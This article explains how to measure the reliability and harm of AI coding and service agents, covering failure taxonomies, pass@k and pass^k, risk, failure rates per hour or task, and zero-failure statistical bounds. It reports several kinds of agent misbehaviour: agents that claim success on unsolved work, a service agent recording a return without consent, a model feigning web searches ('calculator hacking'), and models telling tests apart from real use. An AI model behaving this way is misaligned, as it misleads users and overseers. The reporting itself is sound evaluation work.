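# How reliable AI coding agents and general-purpose software agents are, and how much harm their failures can do

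## What coding agents do and what counts as a failure

A coding agent is a program that does software work for a person. It combines a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with software called a harness. The model takes in text and produces more text. The harness gives the model tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. It runs the model in a loop, carrying out the model's tool requests and returning the results as new text. General-purpose agents work the same way with other software and data, such as a web browser, a calendar or a company's customer records.

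A chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until somebody acts on it, but an agent's wrong command takes effect when the harness runs it. The person who gave the instruction may not be watching by then. Benchmark scores mostly help estimate how often such mistakes happen, rather than how much harm they do.

Any measure of what agents can do soon goes out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation group METR, reports that public models are rapidly getting better at work relevant to AI research and development, and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs in terminals, code editors, Slack and automated build pipelines. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, interactive terminal sessions now start by default in a mode where a classifier, not a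 person, reviews most actions.

### Two runs, step by step

A run begins with an instruction. In an example from Anthropic, a person types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The file auth.ts holds code for logging in, and the tests are small programs that check whether that code works correctly. The harness sends the model this sentence along with standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools. The model first outputs a request to run the tests, and the harness runs them and returns three failures. The model then requests the contents of the login code and its tests. It next requests an edit to auth.ts and a second run of the tests, and this time all three pass. Finally, the model outputs a message that reports the bug is fixed and contains no tool request.

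That last message ends the run, unless a time limit, a spending limit or a person stops it first. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same rule in OpenAI's coding agent, where the loop repeats, sometimes through hundreds of tool requests, until the model stops requesting tools and writes to the user. The work is then complete "from the agent's perspective", but the rule doesn't require anyone to check the result. In one set of 1,750 runs reported in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), one model submitted work every time, and an outside check found that it had solved the problem in 44% of cases.

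A general-purpose agent at a shop's service desk follows the same loop, but also talks with a customer. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests this with a simulated shop that has a database of 1,000 orders, a written policy and a second language model playing the customer. One customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. The policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent has to look up the order, read the policy, work out that the customer must choose, and quote the saving for each option ($54.04 for the return, $41.64 for the exchange). The customer chooses the return because it saves more. The agent asks for confirmation and calls the tool that records the return, and the conversation ends. The grader then checks that the database matches the one correct final state and that the agent's messages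 include both dollar figures.

Agents still often fail at chores of this sort. *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 323 tasks in simulated copies of a game, a music service and a meeting planner, and the best model succeeded in 73.8% of attempts. Many of the tasks require the agent to fetch a complete list before it changes anything. For example, a user may ask it to do something with every unavailable song in their favourites, without saying which songs those are or how many there are. An agent that starts work after reading only the first page of results will miss any songs on later pages, and the resulting playlist will look right even though it is incorrect.

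### Cause, wrong state and visible failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes "fault", "error" and "failure", which everyday speech uses for much the same thing. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a wrong part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of the error, so far as an investigator can establish it.

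Suppose the person in the login example had begun a long session by forbidding any change to how long a login lasts. Models can take in only so much text at once, so the harness eventually replaces the older part of the history with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific early instructions may be lost when this happens. If the summary omits the restriction, that omission is the fault, and the error is the incomplete history that the model now works from. The error stays harmless if the remaining work never touches login times, but if the agent changes them and hands in the result, that is a failure.

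Many errors never reach the user. An agent may make a test fail with one edit and fix the problem with the next, so the user still receives correct code. Counting every error in the log of a run therefore overstates how often the agent fails.

The chain also continues after the run ends because, as Avižienis and colleagues point out, a component's failure acts as a fault in the larger system that contains it. If an agent submits a wrong line of code on Monday, the agent fails that day, but in the company's product the line is a dormant fault until a customer's input reaches it. Anyone who counts failures has to say whether they are counting the agent's or the product's, because both counts are legitimate and can date the same mistake months apart.

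Publications use the terms "error" and "fault" differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows an international standard that puts error before fault. An error can be a mistaken human action, and the fault is how that error appears in the software. Avižienis and colleagues use the order fault, error, failure, which suits agents better because it includes a category for wrong internal state that nobody has noticed.

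### Failed tasks, silent failures and damaging actions

The simplest kind of failure is an unfinished task. The run ends and the tests still fail, or the customer still has the water bottle. If the agent reports this, the person has lost some time and the fee, but can try again.

A silent failure is one that the agent reports as a success and that the available checks do not catch. For example, the edit to auth.ts might return the right answer for the three logins in the tests and for no others. The tests would pass, the agent would report success, and nobody would know to try again. Avižienis and colleagues would call this an "unsignaled failure". They use "silent failure" for a system that delivers no output at all, which is much easier to notice. They also allow for failures in which the system meets its specification but the specification is wrong. Tests are a kind of specification, and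 they usually cover only a small part of what the code should do.

A damaging action is one that causes harm during a run, whether or not the agent completes the task. An agent could repair the login code correctly but also delete a folder of someone's work to free disc space. In a milder example from the service desk, Yao and colleagues note that their agent might record the return without first getting the customer's explicit consent, which breaks the store's policy. The run still gets full marks because the database ends up exactly as the grader expects.

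So a run should be judged both on whether the agent completed the task as required and on what else it changed. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) record the two separately in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They check each run for broken constraints, such as a ban on destructive operations, and grade the violations by severity, since an unintended deletion from a database is much worse than a badly sorted list. How bad an action is also depends a good deal on which system it affects. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a user can restore the earlier version. Anthropic states that no such copy is possible for actions on remote databases, online services or deployments (the release of software to its users), where the only protection is to control which actions the agent may take.

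### Reliability and hazard rate

*A Survey on Formal Verification Approaches for Dependable Systems* (2022) gives the usual engineering definition of reliability as the probability that a system operates without failure for a specified time in a specified environment. Time is one measure of exposure, the quantity against which failures are counted. For agents, exposure could also be measured in steps, tasks, hours of computing or elapsed hours, and the choice can reverse a comparison between an agent and a person. R(x) denotes the probability of no failure up to exposure x under stated conditions. The claim that an agent is "95% reliable" is meaningless without both x and the conditions.

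The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next small unit of exposure, given no failure so far. In steps, if h₁ is the chance of failing at step 1, h₂ the chance of failing at step 2 after surviving step 1, and so on, then

R(n) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ).

When exposure x is continuous, the hazard rate is h(x) = −R′(x)/R(x), the rate at which reliability is falling divided by its current value. If the hazard rate is a constant h, reliability falls exponentially, with R(x) = e^(−hx). For example, a constant hazard of one in a thousand per step leaves a 61% chance of completing 500 steps without a failure.

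An agent's hazard rate, which is its chance of failing at the next step if it hasn't failed already, may not be constant. If most failures come from misreading the instruction, the rate is high during the first steps and fairly low afterwards. If most come from losing track of earlier steps, the rate rises as the run continues. Two agents with the same success rate on hour-long tasks could therefore have very different success rates on day-long ones.

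The hazard per step is also harder to measure for failed tasks than for deletions. An investigator can read the timing of a deletion from the log, but whether a task has failed is usually clear only at the end, because the agent may repair earlier slips. Researchers therefore have to infer the hazard for failed tasks by fitting a model to many runs of different lengths.

Some researchers use "reliability" in a different sense. In *New Paper*, a summary of the study above, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan use "accuracy" for how often agents fail and "reliability" for whether the failures are repeatable, foreseeable and mild. Their measure of outcome consistency is (2p − 1)² for a task with success rate p, averaged over tasks. An agent that fails every run of every task scores a perfect 1, while an agent that succeeds in 80% of runs on every task scores 0.36. This is a sensible measure of whether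 one can predict the result of a rerun, but it doesn't measure whether the agent completes its tasks. So even if "reliability" in their sense has barely improved, the failure rate may have fallen a lot.

### Several runs of the same task

Language models choose their output partly at random, so the same agent can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Two measures summarise k runs. Suppose the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p. The probability that at least one of them succeeds is

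pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

and the probability that all of them succeed is

pass^k = p^k.

If p = 0.8 and k = 8, the same runs of the same agent give a pass@8 of 1 − 0.2⁸, or more than 99.999%, and a pass^8 of 0.8⁸, or about 17%.

The first measure, pass@k, comes from research on short programs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) generated 200 candidate programs for each problem and counted how many passed the tests, which gave steadier estimates of pass@k than generating only k. Pass@k is the right measure when a dependable check can pick out a good attempt and the bad attempts do no harm. Neither condition holds at a service desk, where seven botched returns still do harm even if the eighth succeeds. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for that reason. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, they estimate pass^k as C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share of all possible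 groups of k runs in which every run succeeded, and then average over tasks.

Success rates vary between real tasks, so the simple formula, which uses one p for all of them, can be far off. In the tests, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single runs on the retail tasks. If every task had that success rate, pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or 2%, but the measured value was about 25%. The agent must have been nearly certain to solve some tasks and poor at others. That is better for users than failures spread evenly across tasks, because they can learn which requests not to give it. It also means that pass^k can't be reliably computed from a published average. If half the tasks have p = 1 and half have p = 0.6, the average is 0.8 and pass^8 is 51%, but using the average in the formula would give 17%.

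### Risk

These probabilities don't measure harm. The standard starting point for that is Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), which came out of the nuclear industry's early work on accident analysis. It defines risk as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The answer is a list of scenarios, each with its probability and damage. For the login repair, one scenario might be that the tests still fail (common, an hour lost), another that they pass but real customers cannot log in (less common, a day's sales lost), and a third that the agent wipes the customer database (rare, perhaps the end of the company).

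Kaplan and Garrick object to defining risk as "probability times consequence", because that equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. Rabanser and colleagues nevertheless cite them for that formula. Their safety score is 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity, where a minor violation counts 0.25 and a grave one 1. An agent that commits minor violations in 40% of tasks and an agent that commits grave ones in 10% both score 0.9, though few people would consider them equally safe. The study keeps this score out of its overall average because averaging would hide rare catastrophes. That concern is sound, but it also applies to the safety score itself, which already averages the severity of minor and grave violations.

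A list of scenarios is never complete, so Kaplan and Garrick add a category for everything nobody has thought of and give it a probability too. They use "probability" to mean a degree of belief, and "frequency" to mean what is measured by counting outcomes over repeated trials. There is plenty of data on how often agents fail tasks, but almost none on how often they wipe databases.

The evidence answers some of the three questions better than others. Benchmark runs show how often an agent completes set tasks according to a grader, and repeated or deliberately disturbed runs show how much that result varies. Inspecting work that passed more closely can reveal silent failures. Logs of everyday use record what people asked for, interrupted or undid. Surveys such as Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), with 30,903 responses, record what people noticed and remember. Accident reports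 describe harm that somebody discovered and chose to publish, but they don't count the runs in which nothing happened. The longer history of software failures gives an idea of how large such harm can get.

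## Failures per unit of computation, per task and per hour

In the early 1970s, researchers counted software failures per day or week of testing. In *A theory of software reliability and its application* (1975), John Musa instead counted them per unit of execution time, the time a processor spends running the program. He then converted the results to calendar time so that managers could plan with them. Anyone who counts agents' failures has to make a similar choice between counting per unit of computation, per task or per hour.

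### Why Musa counted execution time

Measuring failures against calendar time had not worked well. Schneidewind, another early researcher, found that the best-fitting failure curve changed from one project to the next, according to Lyu's *Software Reliability Theory* (2002). Musa and Ackerman write in *Quantifying Software Validation* (1989) that "a piece of software that is never executed never fails," and Musa thought the problem with calendar time was that it ignored how much a program was running.

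In one of their test logs, the software seemed to be getting worse when failures were counted by the day, but it had improved a great deal when they were counted by execution time. Testers saw the second failure on day 2 and the third on day 9, but the program ran for only 113 seconds between the two. The last two failures both came on day 73, after the program had run for 1,261 seconds and then another 1,800. It was now running for 20 or 30 minutes between failures, while at the start it had never lasted two minutes.

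Musa and Ackerman add up execution time over every processor that runs the program, so fifty copies each running for an hour count as fifty hours. If the software and the mix of requests stay the same, the expected number of failures is λτ, where τ is the total execution time and λ is a constant failure rate. If people fix faults as they find them, λ falls over time. Musa's *Software Reliability Modeling* reports extensive tests of this approach on more than 20 systems, and Lyu cites later studies that also favour execution time over calendar time.

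Managers still needed dates, so execution time had to be converted to calendar time. The test log covers 98 failures in 11 hours of execution over 73 days, or about nine minutes of execution a day. Musa and Ackerman's program estimated that the software needed about 4.9 more hours of execution to reach its reliability target, and that this would take about 3.3 days, or about an hour and a half a day. The conversion depends on how many testers and how much computer time the project has. It probably also depends on how often testing has to stop for repairs, which would explain why the estimated daily rate was so much higher for the remaining hours.

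Execution time can be hard to measure, and Musa also counted failures per "natural unit", as he called it. Musa and Williams (2014), in *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering*, give examples that include transactions, telephone calls, pages of output and queries. In one calculation, a call-forwarding service is allowed at most 200 failures per million calls. The telephone network accounts for 95 of those failures, the operating system for 4 and the hardware for 1. Because these figures are all per million calls, they can be subtracted from the limit, which leaves 100 for the new software.

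For agents, the natural unit is usually the task, because tasks are easy to count and matter to the person paying. But Lyu warns that the share of successful runs can mislead when runs differ widely in length. An agent that fails 5% of five-minute chores is much less impressive than one that fails 5% of week-long projects.

### A worked example

A simple identity connects the two ways of counting:

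failures per hour = failures per unit of computation × computation per hour.

It gives the expected number of failures, provided that the failure rate comes from the same kind of work.

In an invented example, a person makes one serious error per 2,000 steps and takes 100 steps an hour. An agent makes one serious error per 10,000 steps, and fifty copies together take 100,000 steps an hour. The person makes 100/2,000 = 0.05 serious errors an hour, or one every 20 hours. The agents make 100,000/10,000 = 10 an hour, or one every six minutes. The agents make a fifth as many serious errors per step but take a thousand times as many steps, so they make 200 times as many serious errors per hour.

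The number of copies explains only part of this. A single copy takes 2,000 steps an hour and makes a serious error every five hours, four times as often as the person does.

Now suppose both have to finish the same project, which takes a million steps. The person needs 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work, and makes 500 serious errors. The agents need ten hours and make 100.

| | One person | Fifty agents | Agents relative to the person |
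|---|---|---|---|
| Serious errors per 10,000 steps | 5 | 1 | one fifth |
| Steps per hour | 100 | 100,000 | 1,000 times |
| Serious errors per hour | 0.05 | 10 | 200 times |
| Hours to finish the project | 10,000 | 10 | one thousandth |
| Serious errors in the project | 500 | 100 | one fifth |

The agents' advantage on the project depends on two assumptions. The first is that they need no more steps than the person. If they take five times as many steps because they retry and go down wrong paths, they make 500 errors, the same as the person, and lose the advantage.

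The second assumption is that the amount of work stays fixed, which is doubtful when work becomes much cheaper. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* argues that more capable models make more work worth doing, such as fixing a business process that used to need too much of a specialist's time. If each piece of work had a fifth as many errors, a company that ordered ten times as much work would have twice as many errors as before.

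### Which denominator suits which question

The number of errors per finished piece of work is the right measure for estimating what finished work costs. If each serious error in the example costs $1,000 to fix, repairs cost $500,000 when the person does the project and $100,000 when the agents do it, regardless of how fast either works.

A reviewer's workload depends on how much work arrives per hour, because reviewers have to read the correct work to find the mistakes. If a reviewer can check 2,000 steps an hour, an hour of the person's output takes three minutes to check, while the agents' output requires fifty full-time reviewers. According to TBPN Digest's *OpenAI ships GPT-5 Codex model as coding agent usage grows 10x* (2025), Embiricos of OpenAI was already describing code review as a growing bottleneck in September 2025, when agents ran far less than they do now.

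The damage done before anyone can respond depends on how many errors occur in that time, which is errors per hour multiplied by the response time. If it takes half an hour to notice trouble and stop the work, then on average the fifty agents make another five serious errors and the person makes 0.025. Copies of one model may well make the same mistake at the same time, in which case there would be long periods without errors and then many at once. A fast response does not help with an error that does all its damage at once, such as the deletions described later that agents completed in seconds.

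### Detection and repair take elapsed time

Musa and Williams give a simple formula for how much service a failing system loses:

downtime = length of the interval × failures per hour × average repair time.

In their example, a system runs for 10 hours, fails 0.1 times an hour and takes half an hour to repair each time. It loses 10 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5 hours to repairs, so its availability, the share of time it works, is 9.5/10, or 95%.

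The formula shows why failures per hour matter so much to the people who have to clean up. If every serious error stopped the service and took half an hour to repair, the errors of the person in the invented example would keep the service down 2.5% of the time. The agents, with ten failures an hour, would create five hours of repair work every hour, so about five repairs would be going on at any moment and five repair crews would be fully busy. To keep availability at 95% at that failure rate, each repair could take no more than 18 seconds.

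Repair time in this sense starts only when somebody observes the failure. A silent failure may go unnoticed for much longer than it takes to repair. Suppose each serious error goes unnoticed for two days. The agents, running around the clock, would have about 480 undiscovered errors in the product at any time, while the person, working eight hours a day, would have about 0.8. Other people may build on those errors before anyone finds them.

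Agents can also help find and fix failures, and that part of the response does get faster with more computation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says that coding agents are very good at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. Several teams there held office hours to help researchers with broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Other delays don't depend on computation. If a company's customer checks an account once a month, a missing payment can go unnoticed for up to a month, however many agents that company runs.

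### Why a safety standard has targets per demand and per hour

Engineers who design safety equipment have long used two denominators. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sets one kind of target for systems that are rarely needed and another for systems in constant use.

An emergency shutdown system at a chemical plant is rarely needed. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* that such a system can be broken for months without hurting anyone, as long as the plant doesn't need it during that time. The important measure is the chance that it's broken when it is needed. For systems that face less than one demand a year, the standard therefore limits the average probability of a dangerous failure per demand. A table from the equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs gives the limits, which range from one failure in 10 demands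 at the lowest safety level to one in 10,000 at the highest.

Other systems operate continuously. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?* gives burner control in furnaces and fly-by-wire control of aircraft as examples. If one of these systems fails, the danger may begin immediately. There is no separate "demand" to count, so the standard limits their dangerous failures per hour.

For the first kind of system, Lundteigen and Rausand convert one measure into the other with the same sort of identity as before:

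hazardous events per year = probability of failure per demand × demands per year.

If a plant needs its shutdown system once every two years, and the system fails one time in 200, the plant will have a hazardous event once every 400 years on average.

The boundary between the two kinds of target is partly a convention. Lundteigen and Rausand ask why it should be one demand a year. According to a white paper from NTNU and SINTEF, a university and a research institute in Norway, a related standard for the process industry allows either measure for systems that face frequent but separate demands.

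An agent that restores backups after an outage resembles the shutdown system, and one that administers servers all day is closer to the furnace controller. Most coding agents fall in between, because they receive separate tasks but thousands of them. A company could use either measure for these agents as long as it converts between the two. If it will accept one wiped database in ten years and its agents carry out a million database tasks a year, the chance of a wipe has to be below one in ten million per task. If it gives the same agents ten times as many tasks the next year, the limit drops to one in a hundred million, so a per-task safety target has to be set for an expected number of tasks.

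### Human working time

Studies of agents often use another denominator, the time a skilled person would need for a task. The time horizon, covered later, is measured in this unit. This human time indicates the size of the task and can differ greatly from both the elapsed time and the computation that an agent uses.

The time a piece of work would take without AI can far exceed the time that actually passes. Epoch AI, a research group, studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had language models estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, these estimates added up to more than 24 hours on 8% of contributor-days (one contributor's work on one day), up from 2% a year earlier.

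Human working time doesn't track computation either. A request would take a person the same time whichever model handles it, but the number of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) can vary between models. TBPN Digest reports that GPT-5 Codex, which OpenAI tuned for coding, used about 90% fewer tokens than the standard GPT-5 on easy requests and about twice as many on hard ones.

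This unit lets us compare agents with people without counting steps. The invented project represents 10,000 hours of human work. For each of those hours, the person makes 0.05 serious errors and the agents make 0.01, so the agents again have a fivefold advantage.

An agent's error rate per human hour depends on an estimate of how long a person would take to do the work, and that estimate may be wrong. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that 25.6% of a sample of individual Codex users had made at least one request that was estimated to take a person more than eight hours. A language model made those estimates, and OpenAI calls them directional rather than exact. If the estimates are double the true hours, the calculated error rate will be half the true rate. Epoch AI says its own figures give only an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would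 have built less or something different.

### How fast exposure is growing

Few companies publish how much their agents run, but OpenAI does for its own research organisation. In its September report, the figure was 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday as of mid-August 2026, up from below 1 before June. An agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time, so this comes to almost 25 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, with many agents running at once.

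By October the ratio had risen further, to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026). If agents made as many errors per hour of running time in October as in August, the organisation had over 80% more errors to deal with each day. Errors per hour would have had to fall by almost half to keep the daily number level.

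Exposure appears to have grown faster in dollars than in running time, about fourfold compared with less than twofold. OpenAI valued the median researcher's agent use at a little over $600 a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October, at the prices it charges customers. Emberson finds a similar pace in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Part of the gap between the two growth rates may arise because the running-time figure is an average and the dollar figure is a median. The agents may also have used more computation per hour or more expensive models. A growth rate for exposure should therefore be given with its unit.

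Agents have become more successful over the same months, but probably not by enough to offset the growth in running time. The Rundown AI reports that the share of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The unsuccessful share fell by about 30%, from 77% to 54%, while running time grew more than fivefold. Unless each task now takes several times as much running time, the number of unsuccessful tasks per day has risen. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the improvement may come from people choosing tasks better. Most of these failures are presumably unfinished work, which does little damage.

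As the ratio rises, people have less time to check each hour of agent work. By June, the heaviest 1% of daily Codex users at OpenAI regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a single day. Someone who spent eight hours only checking that work would have less than eight minutes for each hour of it. OpenAI's researchers are among the heaviest users of agents anywhere, so these figures are a poor guide to a typical company today, but they show how quickly exposure can grow once people find agents useful.

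### Comparing steps between models and people

A person's step and an agent's step aren't equivalent, though the worked example treats them as if they were. A single agent step may be a command that rewrites a thousand files, and there is no agreed way to count the steps in a person's thinking. Musa and Ackerman point out that even for ordinary programs, failures per hour of execution time depend on processor speed. The same program fails twice as often per hour on a processor that is twice as fast, because it does twice as much work in that time.

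For processors, a single correction for speed is usually enough. Models are harder to compare, as the token figures for GPT-5 Codex show. Suppose that it and GPT-5 each fail on 1% of easy requests and 20% of hard ones, so that users see no difference in reliability. GPT-5 Codex would still have about ten times as many failures per token as GPT-5 on the easy requests and half as many on the hard ones.

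So the claim that the agents are "five times more reliable per step" means little, because it depends on what counts as a step. The number of errors per hour doesn't, because the unit cancels out. Suppose somebody recounts the agents' work in steps a tenth as large. The agents now make one serious error per 100,000 steps and take a million steps an hour, which still gives ten errors an hour, but their advantage per step has risen from fivefold to fiftyfold. The comparison over a fixed project is also unaffected, provided the project is defined by what gets finished and not by how many steps it takes.

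Failures per hour can also mislead, though less badly. Lyu distinguishes clock time, which leaves out periods when the computer is shut down, from calendar time, which includes them. The example compared an hour of the person's work with an hour of the agents' work, which gave a ratio of 200. But the person works eight hours a day, and the agents can work all 24. Per calendar day, the person makes 0.4 serious errors and the agents make 240, a ratio of 600.

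A harder problem is that Musa's theory may not apply to agents. It uses execution time as a proxy for the number of different inputs a program has received, drawn at random from its operational profile (the usual mix of requests). That is reasonable for a telephone exchange, which handles more calls the longer it runs. But an agent can spend an hour on sixty easy requests or on one hard request, and the risks may be very different. In Musa's models, more execution also always means more expected failures, whereas extra computation on a single task may make a correct result more likely, a possibility examined in a later section.

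A failure rate per token or per agent-hour is still useful for forecasting, as long as the model, the harness and the mix of tasks stay roughly the same. A change in any of them requires a new measurement. Failures per finished task and per hour of elapsed time are safer measures for comparing two models, or agents with people.

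## What a record without failures can prove

A company that can accept only one wiped database in ten million tasks needs to know whether its agents are that reliable. Often the only evidence is that they haven't wiped one yet. The value of that evidence depends on how many runs it covers and how closely those runs resemble future ones.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose that every run fails with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. The probability that n runs all succeed is then (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest p that remains solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so

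p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A thousand clean runs therefore rule out failure rates above 0.3%, at 95% confidence. A service that carries out ten million runs a week would have 30,000 failures a week at that rate.

| Clean runs | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures per ten million runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
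| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 3 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

The true failure rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero, but the clean runs alone can't show that. To lower the bound to 1 in 10 million, the company with the databases would need 30 million clean tasks, which would take 30 years at a million tasks a year. A single failure would raise the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of tasks, so the company would then need about 47 million tasks.

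The 95% means that someone who used this method repeatedly would set the bound below the true failure rate at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that a particular agent's true failure rate lies below the bound. Calculating that probability also requires some prior belief about the agent.

### One failure per billion hours

The best-known reliability target of this kind comes from aviation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives it as fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation in civil transport aircraft. At exactly that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. The target is not absurdly strict, because an aircraft has many critical systems. It officially excluded software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini think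 it unreasonable to exempt software when engineers quantify every other risk.

By the same calculation, a system would have to run for about three billion hours without failure to show that it meets this target. That is about 340,000 years on one machine, or 34 years on 10,000 machines.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered an even stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission. They designed a test that would rarely reject a good system or accept one that was ten times worse. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the test would take an expected 342 years.

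They also looked for shortcuts, such as fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but waiting for the last of those bugs to appear would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and the remaining ones rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused errors only once in about 5,000 years of running.

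Another shortcut is to test faster than real time. A system that receives one input a day and processes it in a tenth of a second could go through enough inputs in about 1.3 years. Agents that handle occasional tasks might be tested this way, but someone or something has to check each answer, and Butler and Finelli point out that this often takes longer than producing it. They also considered combining several separately written programs, but this doesn't prove reliability if the programs share faults.

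According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

The limit these results place on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing someone can afford. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini complain that others had read fixed limits into it, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Cheaper computers had already made much longer tests feasible, and the main doubts were now about whether the test equipment and the check for correct answers could be trusted.

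Agents have made longer records possible. A service with ten million runs a week collects 30 million runs in three weeks, enough to support a failure rate of one in ten million if every run is clean. But if each run lasts half an hour, the service would need more than 11 years to collect three billion hours, and its developer would replace the model many times before then. These runs are also for real customers, who suffer any failures that happen while the record is being collected.

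### What parallel copies add

If the failure rate per hour of execution time is constant, 10,000 copies running for one hour are as informative as one copy running for 10,000 hours. But some failures take a long time to develop. An agent may work well until its history has been summarised twenty times, its log files fill the disc or a password expires. None of the 10,000 one-hour runs would reveal these problems. Butler and Finelli note that if the chance of failure changes during a mission, testers have to estimate it separately for each stage, which takes even more testing.

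Copies of one model also have the same defects. If the model misreads a certain date format, all 10,000 copies misread it, but the record will show no failures from this defect as long as no test contains such a date. Running more copies on the same tasks gives a more precise estimate of the failure rate on those tasks, but no information about other tasks.

### How the assumptions break for agents

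The bound holds only if the test tasks match the agent's operational profile, meaning that each kind of task comes up with the same probability as in real operation (Salako and Zhao, 2022, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*). Suppose an agent fails one in 20 database migrations (changes to how a database is organised) and nothing else. If ten of a thousand test runs are migrations, the agent has a 60% chance of passing all thousand. But at a company where half the work is migrations, it would fail 2.5% of the time, about eight times the supposed upper bound.

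A developer can get closer to the real usage profile by reusing past traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each off after a user message and had a newer model write the next reply. A grading model measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred, and the researchers compared these rates with those after release.

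The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five. The worst one for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the real figure was 35.2. It was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulated and the real environment, rather than from changes in what users asked. That is a bad sign for testing agents, because their runs depend heavily on files and outside services. The same researchers could make simulated tool responses look realistic for coding agents, but only with a combination of resources that few outside testers have: the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to live services.

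The runs must also be independent. If a tester runs 50 tasks 20 times each, and the agent's success depends only on the task, the 1,000 runs amount to 50 observations, and the bound is 5.8%, not 0.3%. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), Salako and Zhao warn that ignoring even slight correlations between failures can, in the worst case, make reliability claims dangerously optimistic.

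Salako and Zhao find that more clean runs can eventually lower an assessor's confidence in a system if the assessor has any suspicion that successes come in clusters. Suppose the assessor is considering two explanations for a million clean runs. If the system fails independently once in 100,000 runs, the chance of such a record is about 1 in 22,000. If the outcomes are perfectly correlated, so that one success guarantees the next, a clean record is almost certain even for a worse system. The second explanation therefore becomes more likely as the record grows. In practice, it could mean that the tests are too easy or that the checker misses failures. A few isolated failures can be more reassuring, because they show that the tests are hard enough to make the system fail and that the checker can detect failures.

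A clean record also applies only to the model and harness that produced it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix to ordinary software can make a program worse by any amount, and that the way to rule this out is to run the repaired version for a long time. A new model changes far more than a typical fix does. Even a single model's behaviour may change over time. Williams and colleagues found that the frequency of the typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's updates to its standing instructions may explain some of that.

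Undetected failures weaken the bound. If the checker catches a share d of all failures, n clean runs show only that p × d is below about 3/n, so the upper limit on the failure rate p is about 3/(nd). The tester usually doesn't know d, but if the checker catches one failure in ten, a thousand apparently clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%.

Finally, the agent has to behave the same way in tests as in real use, and models can often distinguish the two. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records as tests in each group of conventional tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

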